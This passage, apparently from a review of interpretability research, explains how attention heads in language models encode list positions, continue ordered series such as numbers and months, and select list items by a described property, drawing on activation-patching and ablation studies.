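Lieberum and colleagues separated position from letter by changing the labels while keeping the three directions they had found with A to D. With random capital letters such as O, E, B and P, the three directions recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. The new keys and queries pointed roughly the same way as the old ones but were shorter, as if they still encoded "second" but more weakly without "B". With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly even without intervention, and the heads barely attended to the numbers. Changing the punctuation between options or dropping the introductory sentence made no significant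 difference.

These heads are therefore partly general and partly tied to familiar letters, which fits a mix of the sequence and surface readings. Lieberum and colleagues call "Nth item" only a partial explanation. A better test would label the options B, A, D and C, so that each familiar letter is in the wrong place. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses this kind of control for heads that indicate a position in a sequence, with digits, letters and words as labels, both in order and shuffled.

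### A map of list positions in GPT-2

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found a position code that does not depend on labels. They started from a mechanism that earlier researchers had found in GPT-2 small for completing sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A *mover head* in layer 9 copies one of the names, and *inhibition heads* in layers 7 and 8 steer it away from the name that has already appeared twice.

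Merullo and colleagues wanted to know what signal the inhibition heads send. They split each head's OV matrix into 64 components using singular value decomposition:

$$W_{OV}=\sum_{i=1}^{64}s_i\,u_iv_i^{\top}$$

Each component reads along one direction of the residual stream, $u_i$, and writes along one other, $v_i$, with strength $s_i$. They then scored how well the output of a component fits what the mover head's QK matrix reads:

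$$\text{score}(W_1,W_2)=\frac{\lVert W_1W_2\rVert}{\lVert W_1\rVert\,\lVert W_2\rVert}$$

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For whole heads this score was mostly noise. For single components, one or two in each inhibition head stood out, and the top one in head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average. Deleting the top component typically weakened the steering by 7–14%.

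A component with a single output direction can only write more or less of one vector. Merullo and colleagues replaced a head's whole output with different multiples of that vector. At one end of the range, the mover head avoided the first name, and at the other end it avoided the second, whichever names they were. The researchers set these values by hand, so the head's output could not have carried information about the names. The signal amounts to "not the first" or "not the second", as the sequence reading predicts. However, it is only part of the mechanism. Patching it between closely matched prompts removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the right name but reversed the answer only 35% of the time.

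They then tried longer lists. In their Laundry List task, one sentence names several things to buy, and the next repeats all but one in a different order, leaving the model to finish the sentence with the missing item. Varying one component could shift the mover head's attention only to the first or last item. So they took the strongest component from each of three inhibition heads and treated the three strengths as coordinates. They varied each from −100 to 100 in steps of 10, which gives 9,261 combinations, and recorded which item the mover head attended to most.

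In the resulting map, one region selects the first item, another selects the last, and wedges between them select the middle items. Moving from one region to another changes the selected item while the text of the list stays the same. Longer lists divide the space into more wedges, which become small and start to fragment at around nine or ten items. Merullo and colleagues think this is why the model makes more mistakes on longer lists, since it cannot reliably produce a signal that lands in the right wedge.

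To test the explanation, the researchers set the coordinates to the region for the correct item. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three items. With eight items it rose to about 51%, which is what the unmodified model achieves with four. The model did not have to work out the position of the right answer, but the gain suggests that GPT-2 often sets the coordinates outside the correct region on its own. The low accuracy with eight items suggests that crowding causes errors even when the coordinates are set correctly.

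It is unclear how far this extends to larger models. Merullo and colleagues found a similar one-component signal in Pythia-160m, but they did not check whether Pythia-6.9B, which stays accurate up to about ten items, uses the same kind of map. The items in their lists are also fairly evenly spaced, so the map could reflect a rough distance in tokens instead of a count of items.

### Position beside content

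Later work showed that position is only one of the ways models retrieve list items. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) designed pairs of prompts on which three retrieval methods give different answers. In the first prompt of one pair, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They took the residual vector at the last token of the second prompt, from a layer just before the model retrieves its answer, and inserted it into the first prompt.

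| What the inserted vector carries | Answer to the first prompt |
|---|---|
| *Positional*: "the second person" | jam |
| *Lexical*: "Ann" | ale |
| *Reflexive*: a pointer to "pie" | pie |
| Nothing the model uses | tea |

Some questions require the reflexive method. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model has to find "Tim", but the residual vector at "Tim" contains nothing about tea because attention heads cannot read later tokens. The vector at "tea" can store a pointer back to "Tim", which the model can retrieve when it processes the question. To check that the vector carried a pointer and not the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used an answer, "cod", that did not appear in the first prompt. The model did not produce "cod" until they patched one layer later, after retrieval had begun.

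In lists of 20 pairs or triples, position controlled Gemma-2-2b-it's answers almost completely at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of them in the middle. In the middle, the lexical method dominated when the requested word came last in its clause, and the reflexive method dominated when it came first. Answers that fitted none of the three methods tended to fall close to the position the patch indicated. Eight other models, with up to 72 billion parameters, showed the same pattern, although position had more effect in larger Qwen models.

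The number of items matters more than the length of the text. As lists grew from 3 to 20 items, position became less reliable in the middle of the list, but padding the short lists to the length of the long ones changed little. But with about 500 tokens of filler between items, the lexical method weakened and the model relied slightly more on position, even though positional information had almost vanished for all but the first item in the first half of the list.

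Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised these results in a formula for the score of item *i*:

$$Y_i=w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N\big(i;\,i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\big)+w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\}+w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}$$

$i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the items that the three methods point to. The lexical and reflexive terms each add weight to one item. The positional term is a bell curve that also adds weight to the neighbouring items, and it is widest when $i_P$ is in the middle of the list. On a scale where 1 means identical predictions, the formula scored 0.95 on one task with Gemma-2-2b-it. A rule that always chose the exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from treating all items as equally likely.

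That comparison understates the role of position, which is imprecise but matters more than either of the other two methods. A bell curve on its own scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which word the question asked for. Removing position from the full formula lowered the score to about 0.67, and removing either of the other methods always lowered it less.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) replicated the difference between the edges and the middle in Gemma-2-2B. The balance also depends on training. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) applied the same kind of patching to models that answered questions about up to eight objects described in text. Models trained only on text relied on position, while models also trained on images matched the content.

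### Two codes in one head

Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched whole residual vectors, so different heads could still have handled position and content. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) examined individual heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their prompts put nine objects in nine boxes and asked, for example, which box the jam was in. Nine heads attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time.

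For each head, they multiplied queries by keys in two conditions, one in which the box had the same place in the list as the object in question and one in which it did not:

$$\Delta C_{\text{order}}=\mathbb E[\,qk^{\top}\mid\text{same place}\,]-\mathbb E[\,qk^{\top}\mid\text{different place}\,]$$

Comparing lists of the same objects in different orders isolated what the query and key share because of order. A similar comparison, which changed the object in question, isolated what they share because of content. Order usually took up two or three dimensions, and content nine or ten.

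Lee and colleagues then swapped parts of the keys between the correct box and another box. Swapping only the order part moved some of the head's attention to the other box, as did swapping only the content part. Swapping both moved most of the attention, while swapping random subspaces of the same size did almost nothing. A single head can therefore use both codes, and their contributions add up in the attention score, as exact and conceptual matches did in the "Aunt Mary" example. Even heads that select items by meaning seem to carry a little order information, since Sen Sharma and colleagues got slightly better transfer after averaging out that information.

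Position may work poorly in the middle of a list because the order code has so few dimensions. In three dimensions, at most four points can all be equally far apart. Chinchilla's four options are within this limit and form a tetrahedron, but with nine boxes, some places must be closer together than others and so easier to confuse. The same limit would apply to the three coordinates of the GPT-2 map.

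### Is "third" a concept?

A code for "third" that works for any list is abstract in one sense, since it ignores what the items are. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, tested how far this goes. The prompts listed four facts, beginning for instance with "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth". Zhou measured how the residual vector at the end of the prompt changed when the question switched from one person to another. The hypothesis is that

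$$h(\text{list},\text{question})\approx c_{\text{list}}+a_p$$

where *p* is the place of the relevant fact and $a_p$ is the same for every list. If so, the difference $a_2-a_1$, averaged over other lists, should work as a command to move from the first fact to the second. Adding it to the question about Petra should make the model answer "amaranth".

Across all pairs of places, commands of this kind selected the intended fact 84.1% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B, 53.9% in Gemma-3-4B and 36.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. Random vectors of the same length almost never did. Vectors from lists about eating worked nearly as well on lists about pets, jobs or musical instruments after Zhou adjusted their length.

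The code also reflects the order of facts rather than names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In such cases, the model's state was closer to the code for the fact's place than to the code for the name's at least 96% of the time. In Qwen, tests with filler text showed that the vector follows order much more than distance in tokens, so distance alone is less likely to explain codes of this kind.

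Zhou's results also give the crowding explanation a quantitative form. Suppose that noise with standard deviation σ blurs the model's state, and that the model reads the fact whose code is nearest. If *d* is the distance from the intended code to its closest neighbour, then

$$P(\text{wrong fact})\ge\bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\bar\Phi$ is the upper tail of the normal distribution. With *d* = 4σ the model errs at least 2.3% of the time, and with *d* = 2σ at least 16%. In lists of up to eight facts, the codes for later places lay closer together, and the distance to the nearest neighbour explained 82% of the variation in how well the vectors worked within each model.

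Whether this makes "third" a concept depends on whether the code applies to anything besides order of mention. Zhou calls it "a place in the context, not a meaning", and some evidence supports that view. Vectors that Zhou computed from a bare list of names in the same order selected the intended fact less than 4% of the time. A general code for "third in a list" should have carried over better, but the bare list leaves out the facts, so the question has no answer there, and that may change what the model computes. The Chinchilla heads' failure with the labels 1 to 4 also supports Zhou's view.

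A text that lists race results out of order would provide a more decisive test. Suppose it says that Ben finished third, Ana finished first and Carl finished second, and the model is asked who finished first. The answer, Ana, is in the second fact. Researchers could then add the vector that moves from the second fact to the third. If the vector encodes a place in the text, the model should answer "Carl", but if it encodes the concept "third", the model should answer "Ben". None of these studies ran such a test. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) covers some other domains where a general concept should appear, including the nesting of brackets, the indentation of code and the rows of tables.

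Until someone runs this experiment, the sequence reading fits the position code better than the concept reading. If the model answered "Ben", the sequence reading would no longer fit better for the model as a whole. That result wouldn't yet settle the question for any single head, because Zhou's vector acts on the entire residual stream. Showing that a head implements the concept would require repeating the experiment while changing only the two or three dimensions of that head's query that encode order.

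## Heads that continue ordered series such as numbers and months

A model that continues "March, April" with "May" relies on the order of the months, which it learned in training. No head could produce "May" from the arrangement of the prompt alone, so the sequence reading in its pure form does not apply here. A head may have learned an abstract relation, "next in order", that works for months, days and numbers, as the concept reading predicts. Or it may act as a lookup table that stores separate facts about particular tokens, such as "May follows April".

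### Successor heads

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, describe attention heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "3" into "4". To find them, they calculated what each head would write if it attended to a single token *t*. They took the vector $r(t)$ that the model's first MLP outputs for the token, passed it through the head's OV matrix, and applied the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score called a logit:

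$$\ell(t)=r(t)\,W_{OV}\,W_U$$

The head succeeds on "Monday" if "Tuesday" gets a higher logit than any other day. Its *successor score* is the share of tokens on which it succeeds across eight series: numerals up to 200, number words, ordinals such as "first", letters, and days and months, each in full and abbreviated. A successor head is one that scores above one half.

Gould and colleagues found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2 families, although GPT-2 Large had none. In Pythia-1.4B, head 12.0 scored eight times as high as the runner-up. The first MLP does not seem to do the incrementing itself. When the researchers decoded its output without the head, they got the right successor less than 1% of the time, and "Sunday" tended to give "morning".

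The score leaves out the QK circuit, so it does not measure whether the head attends to the right token. It also compares the successor only with other members of the same series. A head whose strongest output for "February" was "third" could still pass if it ranked "March" above the other months.

On ordinary text, head 12.0 did more than increment. Gould and colleagues ran Pythia-1.4B on 128 passages from its training data and replaced the head's direct contribution with its output on other passages. Succession accounted for 33% of the head's benefit to prediction. Copying earlier tokens and forming acronyms each accounted for about 11%, and comparison (predicting a later item than the one attended to, such as "third" after "first") accounted for 10%. But in 64 passages that required the next number or letter of a list, head 12.0 contributed more to the right answer than any other head.

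### Features for the last digit

A lookup table has no need for a common code that links "February", "second" and "2". To look for one, Gould and colleagues assumed that a token's vector is the sum of a part for its place in the series and a part for the series itself,

$$r(\text{February})\approx v_2+v_{\text{month}}$$

and trained two linear maps to extract these parts. Combining the place of one token with the series of another gave a vector that decoded to the right word in every held-out case. The maps also worked on Roman numerals, which they had not encountered in training: the place of "VI" with the series of "Monday" gave "Saturday". The exceptions were "I", "V" and "X", which the model seems to treat as letters of the alphabet.

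The successor head itself handled these combined vectors less well. It gave the right successor 90% of the time when both tokens came from the familiar series, but only 12.5% of the time when the place came from a Roman numeral. For example, given "Monday" with the place of "VI", it produced "VII" instead of "Sunday". So the vectors contain a common code for place, but the head also responds to traces of the original vocabulary that the decoding step ignores.

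Gould and colleagues then broke the vectors into features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few features. For each numeral, they identified the feature whose removal most reduced the probability of the right successor. Numerals with the same last digit tended to share this feature, as 3, 23 and 93 did. On average, 58.5% of the numerals ending in a given digit had the same one. A linear probe trained to read the last digit from numerals also gave the right digit for 94 of 102 other tokens, such as "February" and "twelve" (both 2). Its errors included "January", "December" and three of the seven days.

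The strongest test edits the features. If $f_5$ and $f_7$ stand for the last digits 5 and 7, then

$$r(\text{fifth})-k f_5+k f_7$$

should act like "seventh", where *k* adjusts for how strongly $f_5$ is present. The head's top ordinal for this vector was indeed "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numerals 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. They mostly failed when the new digit was smaller, and in the twenties about two thirds of these edits gave a result that was ten too high. For days and letters, the features could not steer the head at all.

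The failures with smaller digits arise partly because the head gives higher logits to later items than to earlier ones. The last-digit features show no such bias, so the head must also use some other information about size. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, found a similar split in a one-layer model trained to report the largest number so far. Changing the vectors along one direction affected how long the model kept selecting a number, while changing them along the other directions affected which number it reported. The model is far simpler than Pythia, but it shows that attention can use a number's size separately from its identity.

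The failures with days and letters are harder to explain with a single abstract operation. The edited features came from an autoencoder trained mostly on numerals, so it may have missed features that encode a day's position in the week. Stored pairs of consecutive items would explain the result equally well.

### Components shared between series

A model could also continue different series with the same components. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, tested this in GPT-2 small with numerals and number words from 1 to 12 and with the twelve months. They placed the items among other words, as in "Kyle born in February. Bob born in March". They then tested one component at a time by replacing its output with its average over prompts with scrambled items, and discarded the component if performance stayed above 80%. The remaining components form a *circuit*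 for that series.

Lan and colleagues then ran each circuit on the other series, with the rest of the model replaced. They measured how much of the model's preference for the next item over the last item in the prompt survived:

$$\text{performance kept}=\frac{(\ell_{\text{next}}-\ell_{\text{last}})\text{ with only the circuit}}{(\ell_{\text{next}}-\ell_{\text{last}})\text{ in the full model}}$$

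| Circuit kept | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| "John and Mary" sentences | −7% | −16% | −9% |

These percentages measure how much of the model's preference for the correct next item remains after components are discarded, not accuracy. A figure above 100% means that the preference for the next month grew, presumably because some of the discarded components normally reduce it. Each circuit keeps about 80% on its own series because of the cut-off used to decide which components to discard.

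The circuits for continuing numerals, number words and months share eight heads. The circuit for completing "John and Mary" sentences contains more heads than any of these three, but it fails on every series. Similarity of meaning does not predict how well a circuit for one series works on another. Although "3" and "three" name the same number, the numeral circuit keeps less than half of the model's performance on number words, while it does very well on months.

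A better explanation is that some series need more components than others. The number-word circuit has 19 heads, including 13 of the 14 in the numeral circuit, so it unsurprisingly handles numerals well. The month circuit has only 13 heads and leaves out head 1.5, whose removal reduces the numeral circuit's performance by 28%. Removing head 0.1 from the intact model reduces performance by 92% on number words but only 5% on numerals. Such differences could arise even if all three series used the same increment, because the model first has to recognise the items.

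Among the shared heads, head 4.4 detects order. In a prompt with months in order and numerals out of order, it attends from each month to earlier months but not to the numerals, so it responds to order in different kinds of series. Head 9.1, also shared, attends to the latest item and outputs something close to its successor. Its top output for "78" is "79", but for "six" it is "seventh". For "February" it can produce "third", and it did not output the next month when given a month.

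This behaviour is hard to explain with a lookup table of next words, since "third" rarely follows "February" in text. It suggests that head 9.1 works with ranks, at least some of the time. It also means another component has to supply "March". Lan and colleagues decoded the model's leading candidate after each layer and found that it changed from the last item to the next one at the MLP in layer 9 in 91% of number-word prompts and at least 97% of the others. They concluded that this MLP does more of the incrementing than head 9.1.

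In Llama-2-7B, Lan and colleagues found larger circuits of 80 to 90 heads. Removing the heads of any one circuit eliminated at least 96% of the model's correct continuations of numerals, while removing 100 random heads eliminated 3%. The model also failed to continue "uno dos tres" when they removed either of two important heads, 16.0 or 20.17, which is evidence against a lookup confined to English words. However, they tested only a few Spanish prompts, and the model could still continue "seis siete ocho" until they removed a whole set of heads.

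Which heads matter also varies between models. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) removed the five heads that attended most selectively to the latest item of a series in each of three models with about a billion active parameters. In OLMo 1B, accuracy fell by 81 percentage points, but removing five random heads from the same layer lowered it by 58 points on average. In OLMoE 1B-7B, removing the selected heads lowered accuracy by 2 points, while removing the previous-token heads lowered it by 58. These results do not contradict those of Gould and colleagues, who selected heads by their output, but they show that attention to the latest item is a poor way to identify a successor head.

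### Months as numbers

The more recent *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) also supports a shared operation, but in an MLP rather than in attention heads. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model appears to compute 8 + 6 = 14 and then convert 14 into "February".

Feucht and colleagues patched between questions about months and ordinary sums. They trained a method to find a small set of directions in the residual stream that carry the answer, and swapped only those directions. When they patched from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they patched from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model output 14, or sometimes 114. Over 60% of patches in this second direction produced the predicted sum, counting those that came out 100 too high, and none produced a month.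 This suggests that the model computes 14 as an intermediate step rather than looking up "February" directly from "August" and "six".

The model's errors fit the same account. It answered every question correctly when the result fell in the same year, but only 55% of questions when the count ran past December. For many of the questions it got wrong, patching showed that it had computed the right sum but failed to convert it to a month.

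In the MLP of layer 18, 28 neurons do much of this addition, including all the neurons that matter most for months and weekdays. They respond in cycles of 2, 5, 10 and larger round numbers, never 7 or 12. A cycle of 10 tracks the last digit, a pattern Gould and colleagues had also found in much smaller models. This is probably not a coincidence, since Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, found wave-like codes with the same 63 dominant frequencies in the number embeddings of all eight models they compared, which came from three families.

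Weekdays fit this pattern less neatly. When Feucht and colleagues patched from weekdays into sums, the results were four too high, as if Monday were 5. In another experiment, they got the most consistent results by counting Saturday as 0. They do not claim to understand how the model numbers the days. An unexpected numbering might also explain why Gould and colleagues, who assumed that Monday is 1, could not steer days in Pythia. But their probe used the same numbering and still read four of the seven days correctly, so a uniform shift cannot be the whole explanation.

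Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, provide some further support for separate entries. The vectors for weekdays lie in calendar order around a circle. When they moved the vector around this circle at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the output changed little near each day and then jumped between days. Times such as late evening did not fill the gaps either. The days therefore behave like seven distinct states. This rules out the continuous scale that the circle might suggest, but not an abstract "next", because a rule that adds one does not require a value between Monday and Tuesday.

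A shared operation with separate lookups before and after it would explain most of these results. To find the month six months after August, the model has to convert "August" to 8, add 6, and convert 14 to "February", and both conversions are specific to months. Number words and weekdays need their own conversions, which can be missing from a circuit or work badly even when the addition works. It is uncertain whether models also use this method to continue a plain list such as "March, April", which does not require arithmetic. Lan and colleagues found some overlap between the two tasks in Llama-2-7B. Removing three heads that matter for continuing series spoiled 37% of the model's answers to questions about future months, compared with 13% for three random heads.

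The case that individual heads compute an abstract "next" is strongest for numbers and ordinals. The edit from "fifth" to "seventh" changed a head's output as that interpretation predicts, and "February" producing "third" shows that a rank can transfer from month names to ordinals. December would be a useful test for months. A lookup table can store "December, January" like any other pair, whereas a head that adds one to a rank should promote "thirteenth", and a later component would have to change the result to January.

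## Heads that select list items by a described property

When a prompt lists "bus, peach, scooter, phone, pen" and then says "Find the fruit", the model cannot find the answer by matching a repeated word or by going to a fixed place in the list. It has to compare a described property with what it knows about each item. That is the job of a filter function, which returns the items in a collection $\mathcal C$ that pass a test $\psi$:

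$$\text{filter}(\mathcal C,\psi)=\{c\in\mathcal C:\psi(c)\text{ is true}\}$$

Sen Sharma and colleagues traced this operation in Llama-70B to a small group of attention heads they call *filter heads*, mostly in the middle layers. In the clearest case, head 35.19 attends from the end of the prompt to whichever item the prompt asks for, such as the fruit or the vehicle.

### Moving a request from one list to another

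The attention pattern alone does not show that this head does any filtering. Earlier layers might already have found the peach, leaving the head to attend to whatever they picked out. To check, the researchers moved the head's query from one prompt to another, which is called query patching. Sen Sharma and colleagues illustrate it with this pair of prompts:

1. In the *source run*, the model reads "Cherry, Knife, Pants, Ambulance. Find the fruit. Answer:". The researchers save the head's query at the final colon.
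2. In the *destination run*, the list is binder, peach, watch, scooter and phone, and the prompt asks for the vehicle. The head attends to "scooter".
3. In the *patched run*, the model reads the second prompt again, but the researchers replace the head's query at the colon with the saved one. They leave the text and the head's keys and values alone.

The head now attends to "peach", although the prompt still asks for a vehicle. The saved query cannot have encoded the word "peach", which was not in the first list. It also cannot have encoded the peach's position, because the cherry came first in its list and the peach comes second.

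Patching one head seldom changes the model's answer, because the other filter heads still hold the original request. To find a group that could change it, Sen Sharma and colleagues trained a mask, which gives each head *h* in the model a value $m_h$ of 1 (swap the query) or 0 (leave it):

$$q_h\leftarrow m_h\,q_h^{\text{source}}+(1-m_h)\,q_h^{\text{destination}}$$

They call the item that fits the source prompt's request the target. Writing ℓ for an item's logit and *n* for the number of items in the destination list, they chose the mask that minimised

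$$\mathcal L=-\ell(\text{target})+\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{c\neq\text{target}}\ell(c)+\lambda\sum_h m_h$$

The first two terms favour masks that raise the target above the other items. The third penalises every head the mask keeps, so a head stays only if it improves the first two terms by more than the penalty. With λ = 0.02 and 1,024 training examples, the mask kept 79 heads, fewer than 2% of the total.

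A group's *causality score* is the share of prompt pairs in which patching the group makes the target the most probable item in the list. The 79 heads scored 0.863 on 512 pairs, and 79 random heads scored 0. These tests patched the heads at the last two tokens, "Answer" and the colon, because the model may start filtering at "Answer" and pass the result to the colon. Patching at the colon alone gave a score of 0.819.

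The score ignores any word outside the list, and the researchers used only prompts that the model normally answers correctly. The 79 heads also contribute very unequally. Head 35.19 alone raises the target's logit by about 3.5, and the next best head raises it by about 1.4, but more than half of the heads each raise it by less than 0.1 or lower it. There is therefore good evidence that head 35.19 and a few others individually filter by property, but the evidence for the rest applies only to the group as a whole.

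### Other properties, layouts and languages

The training procedure searched for heads that would do well on object categories, so a high score there is not surprising. A harder test is whether the same heads work for properties not used in the search. The table gives causality scores for these heads in Llama-70B and for a separate group that the researchers found in Gemma-27B, a Google model.

| Property in the request | Llama-70B | Gemma-27B |
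|---|---|---|
| Category of object ("find the fruit") | 0.863 | 0.824 |
| Profession ("who is an actor?") | 0.836 | 0.770 |
| Country of a landmark | 0.576 | 0.410 |
| Nationality of a person | 0.504 | 0.305 |
| Rhyme ("which word rhymes with glue?") | 0.041 | 0.018 |

Professions score almost as high as objects, which rules out a group of heads specialised for categories such as fruit and vehicles. The lower scores for countries and nationalities may be due more to the items than to the request. The query can select "Jet Li" as the person from China only if the model has recalled his nationality by the end of his name, before it reaches the question. When Sen Sharma and colleagues put "Recall the nationality of these people:" before the list, the nationality score in Llama-70B rose from 0.504 to 0.625. A similar line for landmarks raised the landmark score from 0.576 to 0.670.

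The heads also worked on longer lists, scoring close to 0.8 with seven wrong items in the list. Sen Sharma and colleagues also tested the property "false". They split a passage into statements, asked the model which were false, and found that the heads attended to the last token of the false ones, such as a claim that Carl Sagan won a Pulitzer Prize for *The God Delusion*. This position makes sense because the model cannot evaluate a statement before it has processed all of it. These are selected examples, though, with no accuracy figure.

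Sen Sharma and colleagues moved queries in Gemma-27B between prompts in English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai. All 25 combinations scored between 0.76 and 0.85, with English to Thai, at 0.852, slightly above English to English. These results count against the surface reading, on which a query from an English prompt should fail in a Thai one. Moving queries between single-line and bulleted lists made equally little difference. Smaller models also have filter heads, with Llama-8B scoring 0.826 and Gemma-9B 0.856 on object categories.

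### What the queries and keys contain

The peach example has another possible explanation. By the final colon, the model may already have computed the first prompt's answer, "cherry", and the query may contain "cherry" instead of "fruit". That query would also select the peach, because a peach is more like a cherry than a scooter is. Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore used source prompts that ask for a fruit when the list contains none. The causality score was still 0.80, so most of the effect does not depend on the source prompt having an answer.

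They also added two queries together, one from a prompt asking for a fruit and one from a prompt asking for a vehicle, and patched the sum into a prompt that asked for something else. In 65% of cases, the model chose the one item in the list that was either a fruit or a vehicle. The reason is that dot products add up:

$$(q_{\text{fruit}}+q_{\text{vehicle}})\cdot k=q_{\text{fruit}}\cdot k+q_{\text{vehicle}}\cdot k$$

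An item that fits either description gets a high score from one of the two terms. The result shows that the two queries interfere with each other fairly little, since the sum would not select vehicles if the fruit query strongly penalised them. It is not evidence that filter heads compute a logical "or", because any attention head would add scores in this way.

The keys carry the other half of the comparison, the information that an item is a fruit. Sen Sharma and colleagues patched in the fruit query as before, and also swapped the keys of two items in the destination list, such as the peach and the phone. The head then attended to the phone, which now had the peach's key. The model answered with the item that had the borrowed key in 432 of 552 cases (0.783). It answered "phone" rather than "peach" because the swap left the values in place.

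Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, found the same division in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images as well as text. Each image was a strip of panels, with a shape and a letter in each panel, and the questions were of the form "What is the letter inside the star?" The researchers patched eight heads at the word for the shape, using a second image and a question about a different shape. When they replaced the queries, the model gave the letter inside the other shape 81.0% of the time. When they gave eight heads the other image's keys instead, the model answered 83.1% of the time as if the shapes were arranged as in that image. The model also used the matching heads for questions about colour.

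Gandikota and colleagues found that the matching heads in that model pass on the location of the panel containing the star, and other heads then fetch the letter from that panel. The output of the filter heads in Llama-70B is less clear. Sen Sharma and colleagues patched this output from one prompt into another that listed the same items in a different order. Two items became more probable, the one selected in the source prompt and the one that occupied the same position in the target prompt. This suggests that the heads write both an item and its position, but later filter heads may also be reading and repeating the request. The researchers call the result somewhat inconclusive.

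### Removing the heads

Patching shows that the filter heads can redirect the model's choice. To test whether the model needs these heads, Sen Sharma and colleagues stopped them from reading the list by letting them attend only to the start-of-text marker when the model produced its answer. They did this for six tasks, searching for the heads separately in each.

| Task | Example | Heads removed | Accuracy after removal | After removing random heads |
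|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select one | "Find the fruit" | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Select one by letter | Same, but the answer is "d" | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Select the first | "What is the first building?" | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Select the last | "What is the last animal?" | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count | "How many vehicles are in this list?" | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Check presence | "Do you see a kitchen appliance?" | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

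Accuracy drops sharply on all four selection tasks when those 45 heads are removed. The 22.5% for "select one" is close to what guessing would give in a list of five or six items. The 0.4% for answers by letter is well below guessing, so removing the heads must do more than stop the model from identifying the right item. It may also stop the model from producing a sensible letter.

Most of the heads found on one selection task also worked on the others, with causality scores of at least 0.7, apart from those found on the version with letters. The queries transferred less well. A query for the last animal did poorly in a prompt for just one item, even though the heads worked well within their own task. Selecting "the last animal" depends on both position and meaning, and the query seems to encode the two in a way that makes them hard to separate.

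Filter heads are also largely distinct from previously described kinds of head. Sen Sharma and colleagues patched the queries of 79 heads of each kind in Llama-70B. Token induction heads scored 0, concept induction heads 0.080, and function-vector heads, which carry a task learned from examples, 0.002. Only 7 of the 79 filter heads were also function-vector heads. The comparison favours filter heads, because the researchers chose them for this score and chose the others for what they output. But removing the other heads also did little damage. Accuracy on "select one" was 98.2% without the concept induction heads and 88.3% without the function-vector heads.

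### When the question comes first

Query patching has almost no effect when the question is moved to the start of the prompt. In Gemma-27B, the causality score falls from 0.824 when the question comes last in both prompts to 0.055 when it comes first in both. Yet the models do the task equally well in either format. Llama-70B, for example, answers 99.3% of questions correctly in both.

Heads attend only backwards, so when the question comes last, nothing the model computes at the word "peach" can depend on the question. The model has to compare the question with every item at the end. If the question comes first, the model can check each item as it reads it and store the result in the residual vector at that item. At the end, it only has to find the item marked as a match. Programmers call the first strategy lazy evaluation and the second eager evaluation.

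Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this explanation by erasing the supposed marks in Llama-70B. They replaced the residual vectors at each item with vectors for the same word from a neutral text that contained no question, so "peach" kept its meaning but lost any mark. Accuracy fell to 46% when the question came first, but remained at 96% when it came last. The 96% result is a control, showing that the replacement vectors still contained enough information for the model to filter the list.

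The researchers then marked the wrong item. For example, a list might contain a watch, a peach, a truck, a monkey and a knife. One prompt asks for the vehicle in this list and another asks for the fruit, with the question first in both. The researchers copied the model's state at the last two tokens from one prompt into the other, one layer at a time. They also replaced the vectors at every item in the list. Only "monkey" carried a mark, because its vectors came from a prompt that asked for an animal, while the vectors for each of the other items came from a prompt whose question did not fit that item.

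When the researchers copied the final state at an early or middle layer, the model tended to answer "monkey", although neither prompt had asked for an animal. At late layers, the copied state already contained the other prompt's answer, and the model repeated it. When the question came last, planting a mark made almost no difference.

The mark seems to mean "this one matches" rather than "this is an animal", since the model follows it when the question is about fruit or vehicles. The final step in this format therefore finds a marked item whatever the item is, which fits the generic sequence processing interpretation quite well. The model uses the concept earlier, when it reads "monkey" and compares it with "animal". Because the experiment replaced whole residual vectors, it does not identify the heads that set or read the mark.

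The two strategies can operate at the same time. Without the marks, accuracy was still 46%, well above chance. In Gemma-27B, a query taken from a prompt with the question last also worked 41% of the time in a prompt with the question first, so the keys there must still carry the items' meanings. A researcher who tested head 35.19 only on prompts that begin with the question could easily conclude that it has little to do with properties.

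### A general operation with a concept as its input

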